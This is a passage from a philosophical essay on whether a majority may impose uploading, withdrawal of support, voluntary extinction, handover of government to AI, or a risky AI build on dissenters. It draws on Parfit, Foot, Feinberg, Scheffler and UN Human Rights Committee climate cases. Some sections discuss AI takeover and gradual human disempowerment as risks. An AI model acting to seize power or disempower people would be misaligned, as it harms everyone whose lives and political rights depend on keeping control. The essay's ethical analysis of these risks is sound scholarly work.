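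Gradual replacement looks more like survival than quick replacement does. If engineers replaced 1% of a dissenter's brain each month, it would be hard to name the month in which the dissenter died. An optimist can then ask why it should matter if the same process took only a minute. A pessimist can argue in the other direction that if quick replacement kills the dissenter, slow replacement does too, over a longer time.

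The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) concluded from puzzles like these that survival is not what matters. Imagine that surgeons put half of your brain into each of two new bodies, and that both people wake up with your memories and character. They cannot both be you, because there are two of them. Yet if only one transplant had worked, you would have thought that you had survived, and two successes can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit thought we should care about the psychological connection, whether or not the resulting person is strictly us. He regarded being destroyed and replicated as about as good as ordinary survival.

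Parfit's view is less useful to supporters of uploading than it first appears. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to become posthuman usually want this because they assume that personal survival matters, which makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond our physical and psychological features. But according to the essay, they usually think it is possible because they assume that identity is nothing more than a pattern of such features. A majority that tells dissenters "you will survive, and that is what you should want" is relying on both assumptions. A consistent follower of Parfit would have to say something more like "you may not survive, but you shouldn't mind". People can reasonably tell themselves this before volunteering, but it is a poor reason for cutting up the brain of somebody who does mind.

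Professional philosophers disagree about whether a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more call it death than survival, and many accept neither answer. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view and towards optimism about surviving uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before uploading destructively.

### Whose theory of survival counts?

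Supporters could point out that states already impose disputed theories of death. In most countries, doctors may declare a patient dead when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if a machine keeps the heart beating. Some families believe such a patient is still alive, but the law usually overrules them. So perhaps a legislature could also define a successful upload as a survivor.

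The comparison with brain death does little to support the majority's case. Doctors apply that definition to people whose brains have already failed, and they don't use the law's reassuring name for the disputed condition as a reason to put a healthy person into it. New Jersey also makes an exception for patients whose religion rejects the definition, so a legislature can leave room for a minority's view of death.

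Waldron's defence of voting on rights does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that society needs a common decision. None is needed here, since each group can act on its own theory, with the 70% uploading themselves and the 30% staying as they are.

The possible mistakes are also very unequal. If the dissenters are wrong about uploading and the majority leaves them alone, they live ordinary human lives and can change their minds later. If the majority is wrong and goes ahead, it kills them. Nobody would ever discover the mistake, since the uploads would say that they had survived. (An upload of a dissenter might be an exception. It would wake up with the dissenter's beliefs, including the belief that the dissenter was now dead.)

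Compulsory uploading might not violate the right to life. If the psychological view of personal identity is true, the plan is an appalling assault on people's bodies but kills nobody. It would still be wrong, because dissenters have a claim over their bodies as well as their lives, and they have waived neither. But that view is disputed, so a majority that relies on it to destroy a dissenter's brain is taking at least a serious chance of killing that person. Dissenters should not have to disprove the theory to be spared.

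### Killing and letting die

The withdrawal plan doesn't require anyone to attack dissenters. Supporters could argue that they would only stop helping, and that letting people die differs from killing them.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) defended this distinction with two cases. In the first, you are hurrying to save five people and have to leave another person to die because you cannot reach everyone in time. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on a narrow road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people think that you may leave the one person to die in the first and may not run over the one in the second. Foot explains this by arguing that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. Killing means starting a fatal sequence of events or keeping it going, while letting die means allowing a sequence that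 is already under way to continue.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn defended the distinction with an argument that bears directly on majority votes. He thought your body and life would not really be yours if others could take them whenever doing so served a greater good. A right against being killed gives you the final say over your own life, but an equally strict right to be rescued would also give you a large say over other people's lives.

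Quinn also thought that some people who do nothing are more like killers than bystanders. Suppose you are on an automatic train that is about to run over a man, and you choose not to brake because you want to get where the train is going. Quinn would treat the train's movement as your own action. By the same reasoning, a majority does more than stand by if it lets automated builders clear a dissenter's village because it wants the data centre they will build there.

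The American philosopher James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance with a man who intends to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The second man kills nobody, but he seems just as wicked. We can agree with Rachels about these two men without accepting his general conclusion, since the distinction could still matter in other cases. But agreeing about them is enough to condemn a withdrawal plan whose purpose is for the dissenters to die out.

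### Turning off what everyone built

Switching off a life-support machine is hard to classify as killing or letting die, because a doctor acts but the patient dies of the disease. In 1993, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that the answer depends on who provided the aid and whether it still needs that person's effort. A boy who stops a leak in a dike with his finger and later walks away lets the town flood. A worker who seals a cracked pipe full of poison and removes the seal a year later kills the people who drink the water. He provided the protection himself, but it no longer needed his effort. Someone who removes protection that another person provided usually kills too, like a greedy relative who sneaks into a hospital and turns off a ventilator.

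An engineer who resigns from a power station is like the boy at the dike. Officials who switch off an automated dam that would have run for years without them are more like the worker who removes the seal. If dissenters helped pay for the dam and still help maintain it, the officials also resemble the relative in the hospital.

Much of what keeps dissenters alive is not the majority's to take away. Earlier generations built many of the roads and reservoirs and bred the crops. Dissenters have paid taxes for decades, and some of them run the water pumps. The 70% may withdraw their own labour, but they may not shut off the whole water system as if they alone had provided it.

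Supporters own some things outright. A farmer who voted yes might want to cover her wheat fields with solar panels to power the successors. One farmer can do this without hurting anyone, but if every farmer did it, dissenters would starve. Locke argued in his *First Treatise* that a person with no other means of living is entitled to what he needs from someone else's surplus. Nozick recognised far fewer duties to help, but he too denied that anyone may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. So even philosophers who defend property rights do not think owners may withhold everything that other people need to survive.

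Dissenters may also have become dependent because of how their society is organised. Most people in cities cannot grow their own food and never had much reason to learn. A supporter of the plan could fairly refuse them permanent support because they chose their jobs, benefited from the arrangement and were never promised food for life. But these are weak grounds for refusing them time to prepare, just as a guide may give up guiding but may not resign halfway across a glacier.

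### Eight billion people, then 800,000

Suppose that supporters leave voluntarily, by dying or uploading themselves, and that nobody takes or destroys anything. Of the world's 8 billion people, 70% leave at first, and more people join voluntarily until 99.99% have gone. The figures below assume that leavers come evenly from every place and occupation.

| Who remains | After 70% leave | After 99.99% leave |
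|---|---|---|
| In the world | 2.4 billion | 800,000 |
| In a city of 1 million | 300,000 | 100 |
| In a town of 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| At a power station with 500 workers | 150 | 1 for every 20 stations |
| Nurses, if 1 person in 250 is a nurse | 9.6 million | 3,200 |

The world had roughly 2.5 billion people in 1950, so 2.4 billion could run a modern economy. The danger would come in the first months. A hospital that lost 70% of its nurses would also lose about 70% of its patients, but a power grid needs almost as many workers to serve 3 million customers as to serve 10 million. The shortage of grid workers would be worse if engineers were keener on uploading than farmers were.

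After 99.99% of people have left, electricity would probably fail first, within days or weeks in most places, because somebody has to keep supply and demand in balance. Medicine would fail more slowly. Pharmacies would hold far more insulin than the remaining diabetics could use, but insulin needs refrigeration and expires, and making more takes factories, chemicals and spare parts from many countries. A year's supply of food for 8 billion people could in theory feed the remaining 800,000 for 10,000 years, but nearly all of it would rot. Farming would last longest, since land, seed and hand tools would be plentiful and people farmed without electricity for thousands of years.

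Where the remaining people live matters as much as how many there are. If 800,000 people, about twice Iceland's population, lived together in one fertile region with a working dam, they could have farms, schools and some sort of hospital. Many of them would die of infections or broken legs if they were scattered at one person to a town. No one knows how few people could keep modern medicine going, because small rich countries like Iceland import most of what their hospitals use.

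There is no obvious percentage of people who must leave before leaving counts as killing. Each person may be free to leave, and the last to go has no weaker claim to that freedom than the first. But they still have duties about how they leave. Feinberg points out that people depend on one another, so those who remain have grounds to object to being abandoned suddenly, and those grounds get stronger as more people leave.

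The leavers' clearest duty is to make dangerous things safe. If the staff of a nuclear power station walk out and the reactor melts down, they have done more than fail to help the dissenters nearby, because they helped create the danger. The same is true of chemical plants and large dams. Leavers should also give notice, teach the skills that the others will need, leave tools and stores in working order, and help scattered dissenters move closer together if they want to.

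Whether leavers owe continuing help depends partly on what happens to them. Leavers who die can't maintain equipment themselves. But if they live on as uploads, or leave capable AI systems behind, machines could grow food and make medicine for 800,000 people with about one ten-thousandth of former economic output. Even philosophers who doubt that there are strong duties to rescue usually think you should save a stranger when doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

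### When failing to provide violates Article 6

The distinction between killing and letting die matters less in human rights law. In paragraph 3 of its General Comment, the Human Rights Committee says Article 6 protects people from acts and omissions that are intended or can be expected to cause an early or unnatural death. Under paragraph 6, a deprivation of life can also be unintentional, as long as it was foreseeable and preventable. A government that turned off a city's water could not defend itself by saying that the residents died of thirst, or that it had hoped they would find water elsewhere.

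The Committee also reads Article 6 as protecting a life with dignity. In paragraph 26, it tells governments to deal with conditions in society that threaten life, and where necessary to ensure access to food, water, shelter, health care, electricity and sanitation. A withdrawal plan would take away nearly everything on that list. Nell Toussaint, an undocumented migrant with serious illnesses, was still alive in 2018 when the Committee found that Canada had violated her right to life by denying her essential health care.

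The state's duty to protect people from private threats covers only reasonable measures that do not burden it disproportionately. A government with 100 citizens left in its capital could do very little, so the duty would have to take effect before the departures, while the government still had officials to plan for them.

Under other paragraphs, states must make sure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. So a country that made most of the world's insulin might not be free to close its factories overnight. The Committee also says that states owe a heightened duty of care to people in state-run places that restrict their liberty, such as refugee camps. If the majority moved dissenters to a settlement and controlled who could leave, it would take on more responsibility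 for their lives.

Article 1(2) of the Covenant looks even more promising for dissenters: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." *Existence and Survival* (Comar 2023), an article on Indigenous rights and climate change, shows that the Committee has applied this rule to Indigenous peoples. In 1999, for example, the Committee told Canada that the right of self-determination protected Aboriginal peoples' means of subsistence. An Indigenous people that voted no could therefore object if its neighbours took its fishing grounds to build server farms.

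But ordinary dissenters in Lima do not form a people of their own. Individuals also cannot bring complaints to the Committee under Article 1, because the right belongs to peoples. The Committee therefore tends to deal with lost livelihoods under other articles. When Peru diverted a river and thousands of animals died, Ángela Poma Poma complained that her community had lost the llamas and alpacas it lived on. In 2009, the Committee found a violation of Article 27, which protects minority cultures, partly because nobody had consulted the community.

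### Two cases about rising seas

The Committee has not considered a withdrawal plan, but it has decided two cases about people losing the land they lived on. Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a Pacific country whose islands rise no more than three metres above the sea. New Zealand refused him protection and deported him in 2015. He argued that his return violated his right to life, because salt water was ruining crops and wells, and because people had died in fights over land.

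The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) rejected Teitiota's claim. The Committee accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. But it found that growing crops there was difficult, not impossible, and that Teitiota had not shown that he would have no drinkable water or no other way to support himself. He expected the islands to become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, which the Committee thought left time for Kiribati, with foreign help, to protect its people or move them. The Committee added that life in a country facing submersion could become incompatible with dignity before the sea covered it.

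Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin pointed out that water can be called potable and still be unsafe for children, and thought New Zealand should have had to prove that the family would have safe water. Duncan Laki Muhumuza objected to waiting for deaths to become frequent before finding a threat to life. He compared New Zealand to someone who forces a drowning person back into a sinking vessel and justifies it by saying that there are other passengers on board.

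The case is weaker evidence about withdrawal than it may seem, because the Committee was deciding whether New Zealand's courts had judged the risk in a clearly arbitrary way. That is much easier for a government to pass than a test of whether it has protected people properly.

In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the defendant was the government responsible for the land. Daniel Billy and other Torres Strait Islanders live on low islands where floods have damaged homes and graves, salt has killed gardens, and crayfish have become scarce. Islanders had been raising the problem since the 1990s, but Australia was slow to build sea walls. Australia argued that the right to life does not include a right to a life with dignity, since a separate treaty covers social and economic rights. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected this, citing the Covenant's preamble, which refers to freedom from fear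 and want.

Even so, the majority of the Committee found no violation of Article 6. The islanders had not shown that their health had suffered or that they faced a real and foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship. Australia had started building the walls, and the members again thought that 10 to 15 years left time to act. They did find violations of Article 17, which protects home and family life, and of Article 27, because Australia's delay had already damaged homes and culture. Gavouneli notes in *Introductory Note to Views Adopted by the Committee Under Art. 5(4)* that this was the first time the Committee had found a state in breach of the Covenant for failing to act on climate change.

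Five members thought Australia had also violated the right to life. Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin argued that the majority had borrowed too strict a test from refugee cases. They preferred to ask whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable, as the Committee had done in a case about pesticides in Paraguay, and thought lost crops and flooded houses met that test. Hernán Quezada Cabrera argued that insecurity about the islands' future was already depriving people of a dignified life. The fifth member was Muhumuza, who had dissented before.

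Carlos Gómez Martínez dissented in the opposite direction. He asked how the Committee could find Australia's measures inadequate to protect homes and culture if it could not find them inadequate to protect life. The commentary *C.C.P.R., 21 July 2022, Daniel Billy and Others v Australia* suggests that the findings can differ because Australia still had time to save the islanders' lives, if necessary by moving them, but moving them would not preserve their homes or way of life.

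Under these decisions, losing your land, work and culture can violate the Covenant without violating Article 6. The right to life applies when particular people face a real and foreseeable danger of going without food, water or care, and the government has no adequate plan to prevent it.

Dissenters facing a withdrawal plan would probably be on the protected side of that line. The Committee relied on the fact that Kiribati and Australia were trying, however slowly, to keep people safe. A majority that voted to stop supplying food and electricity would be more like a government that decided to take down the sea walls. It could not ask dissenters to wait because someone might still intervene, when it had itself promised not to.

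But the majority could change its plan and move dissenters to a settlement with farms, a clinic and reliable power. That might satisfy Article 6, and dissenters would then have to object to the move under their rights to home, family life and culture. Under the Committee's reasoning, the right to life gives dissenters a strong claim to be kept alive somewhere but a much weaker claim to stay where they are.

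### Losing a livelihood when nobody decides to take it

Even without a withdrawal plan or a vote, people could lose the means of living. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen as AI replaces human workers. People can now buy food largely because employers need their work and pay them for it. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century. If AI did nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, people would lose that income unless governments redistributed wealth on a scale never seen before.

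In the milder version, people keep a comfortable income from investments or welfare payments but lose influence over the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop maintaining supply chains that serve customers with no money. The economy keeps growing while food becomes unaffordable. Some things might still be cheap, such as virtual worlds full of AI companions. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* calls this incapacitation, though it focuses mainly on AI systems that seize power deliberately.

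Governments might not step in. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI usage, compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil. Neither depends on its citizens' work, so both have less reason to look after them. The paper overstates the case by falsely claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries suggest that a government with other income may provide generously for its citizens while giving them little power to insist on it.

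Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs organise, strike and vote, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. This is a reasonable objection to treating disaster as likely. Kulveit and colleagues give some reasons to think resistance would fail, such as workers losing their power to strike and companies that profit from AI gaining political influence. But neither side can point to a past case, because no economy has ever been able to do without human labour.

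*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, which makes it hard to accuse anyone of killing. A company that replaces its staff has not starved anyone, and neither has a data centre operator that outbids a farm for electricity. Each has only done what its competitors were doing. But Nozick's rule about the water hole still applies to the combined result, because people may not end up owning everything others need to live, even if they bought it piece by piece at fair prices.

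Intention matters less under Article 6, because a state's duty to protect life covers foreseeable threats from companies even if no one intended the deaths. Widespread hunger among people without work is among the most foreseeable of these threats, and a government that taxed AI profits could afford to prevent it. If voters had approved the change after a public debate about its dangers, the government would find it even harder to claim that it had not foreseen them.

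## Does the right to life include a right that humanity continue?

A government could guarantee every dissenter food, medicine and protection and still end the human era, either through a last-generation plan that leaves no children or through a handover plan that puts AI in charge. If either plan worked as promised, nobody would die early, so a dissenter who appeals to the right to life has to argue that the right covers more than their own survival.

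The argument that it doesn't starts from the premise that the right to life is a claim somebody holds. In the sense relevant here, Feinberg takes it to be a claim not to be killed or allowed to die, and separates it from the welfare rights listed in twentieth-century manifestos, such as a right to education. Neither plan kills living people or lets them die, and the people whom a last-generation plan prevents from existing can't hold a claim. That plan may be a terrible idea, but on this argument it doesn't violate anyone's right to life.

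### Rights that depend on being born

Feinberg thought future people have rights against us. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, he compares them to shadowy figures in the distance. We can't tell who they are or how many there are, but we still must not throw bombs in their direction. He argues that, in the same way, we must not leave our descendants a planet full of rubbish.

Feinberg calls the rights of future generations contingent, because they depend on their holders coming into existence. Once people exist, they will have an interest in clean air and fertile soil, and we can protect that interest now. But nobody has an interest now in coming to exist. Feinberg imagines the whole world converting to an ascetic religion that requires celibacy, and our species dying out within a few decades. He calls this "a deeply moving tragedy" but is inclined to think it would "violate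 no one's rights". He admits there could be a reason he has not thought of for a right to come into existence.

The word "contingent" also protects some people under a last-generation plan. If a couple has a baby in defiance of the plan, that baby exists and has the same right to life as everyone else. A government therefore could not close children's hospitals on the ground that no more children were supposed to be born. It also could not close maternity wards to enforce the plan, because women who gave birth without care would face a real and foreseeable danger of death.

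### Finneron-Burns and the principles nobody could reject

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from a different theory, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, but reaches a conclusion close to Feinberg's. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". To test a plan, a contractualist asks how a principle permitting it would burden each person, and how forbidding it would burden others.

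Scanlon counts only the objections individuals have to a principle, each taken separately, so a million people with mild headaches cannot add theirs together to outweigh one person's agony. He also excludes impersonal objections. Someone can reject a principle because it would leave him in pain, but not simply because the universe would contain less beauty.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

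- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
- It would cause people various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. The loss of civilisation is an impersonal reason, unless it makes some person's life worse. She also argues that we don't wrong the unborn by not creating them. We wrong people when we fail to take their interests into account, which means ignoring a burden they would have to bear. If we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, that person never exists and so never bears a burden. She adds that existence isn't an interest at all, because a person has to exist before having any interests.

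She also worries that the opposite view would make ordinary daily activities wrong. Almost anything people do can affect who meets whom and which children they conceive. If everyone who might have existed could object to never existing, hardly any principle would withstand their objections.

On this account, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it happens. A killing plan is plainly wrong. If everybody freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result, nobody would have an admissible objection. A last-generation plan that left some people traumatised falls between these cases. Those people would have an objection of their own, which is much like a claim in Hohfeld's sense because the plan would wrong them in particular. But they would be objecting to suffering, since the plan would not shorten their lives.

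Their objection also has to be weighed against other people's. A principle that forbade humanity to stop having children would require somebody to have them, and few burdens are heavier than bearing and raising a child you don't want. So I doubt that dissenters could reasonably reject a principle that let other people remain childless, though they could certainly reject one that let officials enforce childlessness.

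### Why the plan needs everyone's agreement

All of Feinberg's converts choose celibacy, but in the 70/30 vote many of the dissenters will want children. If just 1% of the 2.4 billion dissenters, or 24 million people (roughly the population of Taiwan), went on having families, humanity would continue.

A last-generation plan therefore ends humanity only if almost everyone joins in, or if officials stop dissenters from having children. Philosophers who find voluntary extinction permissible are not defending forced sterilisation. Whatever we think about the unborn, force would wrong the dissenters, although it would not usually kill them.

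The harder case involves no force. Suppose that everyone who could have children freely decides not to, and the remaining dissenters are too old, infertile or unable to find a willing partner. They can't complain that anyone has physically harmed them, so they would have to object on behalf of the unborn or the dead, or explain how the end of humanity would affect their own lives.

### Do people who might have existed have claims?

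Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists could allow merely possible people to have claims. They rely on a late paper by Parfit, who thought that existing could be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Suppose a couple could have a daughter who would enjoy her life, so that existing would be good for her. If they don't have her, that isn't worse for her, because she never exists, but they have passed up an outcome that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek think failing to provide such a benefit could be a ground for objection, just as imposing a burden is.

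Their best evidence is the case of a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Most people think we would wrong that child by creating it. If so, the kind of life a person would have can matter morally when we decide whether to create them. It then seems arbitrary to treat a miserable life as a reason against creating someone but not treat a happy life as a reason in favor.

They answer the worry about paralysis by making these "existential" claims weaker than the claims of people who already exist. They also concede that their arguments would not force an unwilling contractualist to accept such claims.

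Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, offers a way to treat the two children differently. She discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. In her illustration, the pill raises each living person's well-being from 8 to 10, but many future people who would have had lives at 10 never exist. McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes things worse, and that the explanation must refer to those missing people, who matter for their own sakes.

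Roberts agrees that they matter, but she points out that a person can matter even if some of the losses that person might suffer don't. She suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss counts because that child exists and suffers, but the happy child's loss doesn't, because a child whom nobody conceives never exists. Roberts says our parents had to do well by us if they had us, but they didn't have to have us.

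She doesn't prove this principle, and anyone who already thinks that extinction wrongs the unborn will probably reject it. But the principle does show that the case of the miserable child is not decisive evidence that anyone has a claim to be created.

Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the claim to receive a life that they describe is different from a claim to keep one. If the right to life included both, a couple using contraception would be infringing it, if only slightly. Existential claims could also work against the dissenters. In ‘Humanity’, published in *The Monist*, Finneron-Burns points out that uploads or conscious AI systems might have lives much better than merely worth living. Anyone who opposes extinction because it would prevent good lives has to explain why it would be bad if artificial minds lived them instead. Possible successors are possible people too, at least if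 they would be conscious, and there might be a great many of them.

### What the living owe the dead

If extinction can't wrong the unborn, it may still wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong our forebears who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff will die without one, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think a generation that ended humanity would similarly waste the sacrifices earlier generations made for the future.

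In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replied that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means, and that the argument assumes without support that coming into existence can benefit people. She also denied that there is any trust to betray, because trust requires an agreement and nobody has made one with their ancestors. In her view, if you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping that they will start a college fund for their children, and they remodel their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed you.

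Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, think the neighbours betray your trust, though perhaps justifiably. You trusted them to respond to the reasons your sacrifice created, and that kind of trust doesn't require an agreement. As for existential benefits, they say the complaint belongs to the people who made the sacrifices, so they need not claim that the unborn have one. They do assume that a good life can be good for the person who gets it. They defend this by pointing to our gratitude to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped avert a nuclear war by treating a missile warning as a false alarm. Many people alive today would never have been born if that war had happened, so he can't have made them better off than they would have been otherwise, yet their gratitude makes sense.

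This is a fair answer to the charge that they assume what they need to prove. Their argument is weaker as a reason to keep humanity going against people's wishes. They accept that obligations to the past should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life, but a duty to have unwanted children would fit badly with many people's. Feinberg thinks the dead can have claims on the living, for example about their wills and reputations, but that these claims fade over time. We owed it to the Kennedys not to spread damaging lies about them among their contemporaries, but historians may write what they like about Julius Caesar. So a grandmother who emigrated for her grandchildren's sake may have a claim on them, but a Bronze Age farmer probably has none on us.

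Kaczmarek and Beard say that the duty is to make the most of a sacrifice, whatever the person who made it hoped for. A supporter of replacement could accept this and argue that AI successors would make more of our ancestors' work than we can. Dissenters would then also have to show that humans would make the best use of the inheritance.

Nobody can take the life of someone who is already dead, so if our ancestors have a claim, it is that others not waste what they gave.

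### Growing old in a society that is closing down

Dissenters have a more personal complaint. Imagine a teacher who is 30 in 2050, cannot have children, and voted against replacement. Everyone else freely decides to stop having children, and the last baby arrives that year. Her last pupils leave school in 2068, when she is 48. In 2100 she is 80, and the youngest person in the world is 50. Machines look after her well. (If they did not, she would have the complaints about lost services that dissenters have under a withdrawal plan.)

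*The Afterlife*, by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), gives the best account of what she has lost. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after we die. He asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Most people would be horrified, partly because everyone they love would die. To set that reason aside, he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in this scenario has to die early, but he still expects "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair".

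Scheffler thinks many activities would lose their point. Cancer research is one example, because success may be decades away and its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Writers and scholars would lose their future audience. People who keep up a religion or a language, or work for the good of a nation, would know that the religion, language or nation was about to end. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might become less rewarding, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. In James's novel, people lose interest in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it.

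Scheffler then points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. But most of us would see it as a catastrophe if no new people were to follow us. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of strangers who have not been born matters more to us than our own survival does.

Scheffler considers the objection that people in the novel suffer from disappointed expectations, and that a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would take this as calmly as we take our own mortality. He finds this hard to believe and thinks such people might lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start. Nobody can check which view is right, and Scheffler, whose main evidence is the novel, says openly that he is speculating.

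A last-generation plan would also differ from the novel because people would leave behind artificial successors, which might read our books, continue our physics and remember us. That could comfort a physicist more than a cancer researcher, whose work would be of no use to software, and it would probably not comfort the teacher much. Finneron-Burns suggests that people care who carries on human activities because they feel kinship with their own kind. Supporters of replacement may feel less of this kinship, or may feel it towards AI, and would then find the plan easier to live with.

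### Losing a purpose and losing a life

The teacher could suffer an enormous loss without losing her life. In Scheffler's example, everyone's lifespan is unchanged, so she lives to the same age whether or not children are being born, but her remaining years mean less to her if none are.

A sceptic could also ask how long humanity would have to continue to satisfy her. Oxford University Press's *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…* includes an extract in which Scheffler discusses a boy in the film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thinks the boy might have a point if the end were coming soon after his own death. The teacher's complaint, then, is that the end is too near. A right that humanity continue for ever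 would be impossible to satisfy, and a right to any shorter period would be hard to justify. We can still have reasons to want more time, even if we don't know how much we are entitled to.

Scheffler himself talks mostly about reasons. In his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, he argues that our existing values and attachments give us powerful reasons to care about our descendants. In her review, Hilary Greaves lists these as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity, and explains that he is looking for reasons other than moral duty. Such reasons could persuade people to have children, or to vote no, but they don't give the teacher a claim on other people to have children for her sake. Similarly, the last speaker of a language suffers a real loss, but she can't require her neighbours' children to learn it.

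Despair can lead to suicide, however. In James's novel, suicides increase once people believe that the infertility is permanent. A government carrying out a last-generation plan could foresee something similar, and its duty to prevent suicide would require it to offer serious help. But suicides may also increase when a town's main employer closes, and we usually conclude that the workers need support, not that their right to life requires the employer to stay open.

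The closest idea in human rights law to the teacher's complaint is the Human Rights Committee's concept of a life with dignity. One Committee member applied it to the Torres Strait Islanders' insecurity about the future, but the majority found no violation of Article 6. The Committee would therefore be unlikely to find a violation where everybody was safe and well fed.

### A handover that leaves everyone alive

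The complaint about lost purpose is weaker under the handover plan, because children are still born, the teacher still has pupils, and a cure for cancer would still help someone. But the teacher loses any say in how people live. If the AI governs well, she may not notice much difference until she wants to change something.

Humanity might end, in a sense, even with billions of people alive. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, and adds that people might also lose their intelligence by depending too much on technology. She also imagines a world in which everyone lives wretchedly, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in these cases, but she thinks humanity does not, because she defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would also end if uploads or AI replaced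 us, even if they could do everything we do.

By this test, humanity would survive a handover if people continued to argue, invent things and write songs under an AI government. If they let machines do all their thinking for several generations, humanity might end without a single early death. Finneron-Burns also notes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. The right to life belongs to individuals, so it can't settle that conflict in humanity's favour.

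Locke gives dissenters a better argument. In section 17 of the *Second Treatise*, he says that someone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person, who may reasonably suppose that he would also kill when he felt like it. On this view, freedom from absolute power protects people's lives, so a handover threatens their lives from the day it takes effect. The strength of this argument depends on how likely AI rulers are to harm people. If a handover kept everyone safe, as the plan promises, nobody would lose their life, but Locke could still call it illegitimate. Colonial rulers likewise wronged their subjects even where they provided good hospitals.

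Both plans can violate rights other than the right to life. Forced sterilisation violates a person's bodily integrity. Under the Covenant, it would also conflict with the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 7, the protection of privacy and family in Article 17 and the right to found a family in Article 23. The Rome Statute lists enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity. A permanent handover would conflict with the political rights in Article 25, because even if 70% of citizens decide never to vote again, they cannot give up the votes of the other 30%.

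## Does exposing everyone to a risk of death violate the right to life?

A risky-build plan, like the last-generation and handover plans, could leave every dissenter alive. The majority votes to build a successor AI that has, say, a 5% chance of killing everyone, and hopes that it won't. If everyone survives, the plan has killed no dissenter, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to claim that their rights were violated. So it is hard to say when, if ever, the majority violates anyone's right to life.

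Exposing everyone to a risk of death might itself violate the right to life, whether or not anyone dies. But people impose risks of death on one another every day. Anyone who drives to the shops may hit a pedestrian, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020) pointed out that lighting a gas stove puts the neighbours at a tiny risk of an explosion. If every such risk violated the right to life, nobody could drive or light a gas stove without violating it.

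Suppose instead that a risk of death violates someone's right to life only if it kills them. Dissenters would then have no complaint before the launch, the only time a complaint could help prevent human extinction. A man could also play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and, if the gun didn't fire, claim that he had respected the stranger's rights, which hardly anyone believes. An acceptable theory of imposed risk must imply that the man with the revolver acts wrongly and the driver does not, and the dissenters need to know which of the two the majority resembles.

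### One chance in twenty

The 5% figure is hypothetical, but AI researchers have given similar estimates. In a large 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 5% chance that all of them die amounts to 410 million expected deaths, more than the population of the United States. About 2.4 billion people are under 18. They account for 120 million of those expected deaths and would have had no vote.

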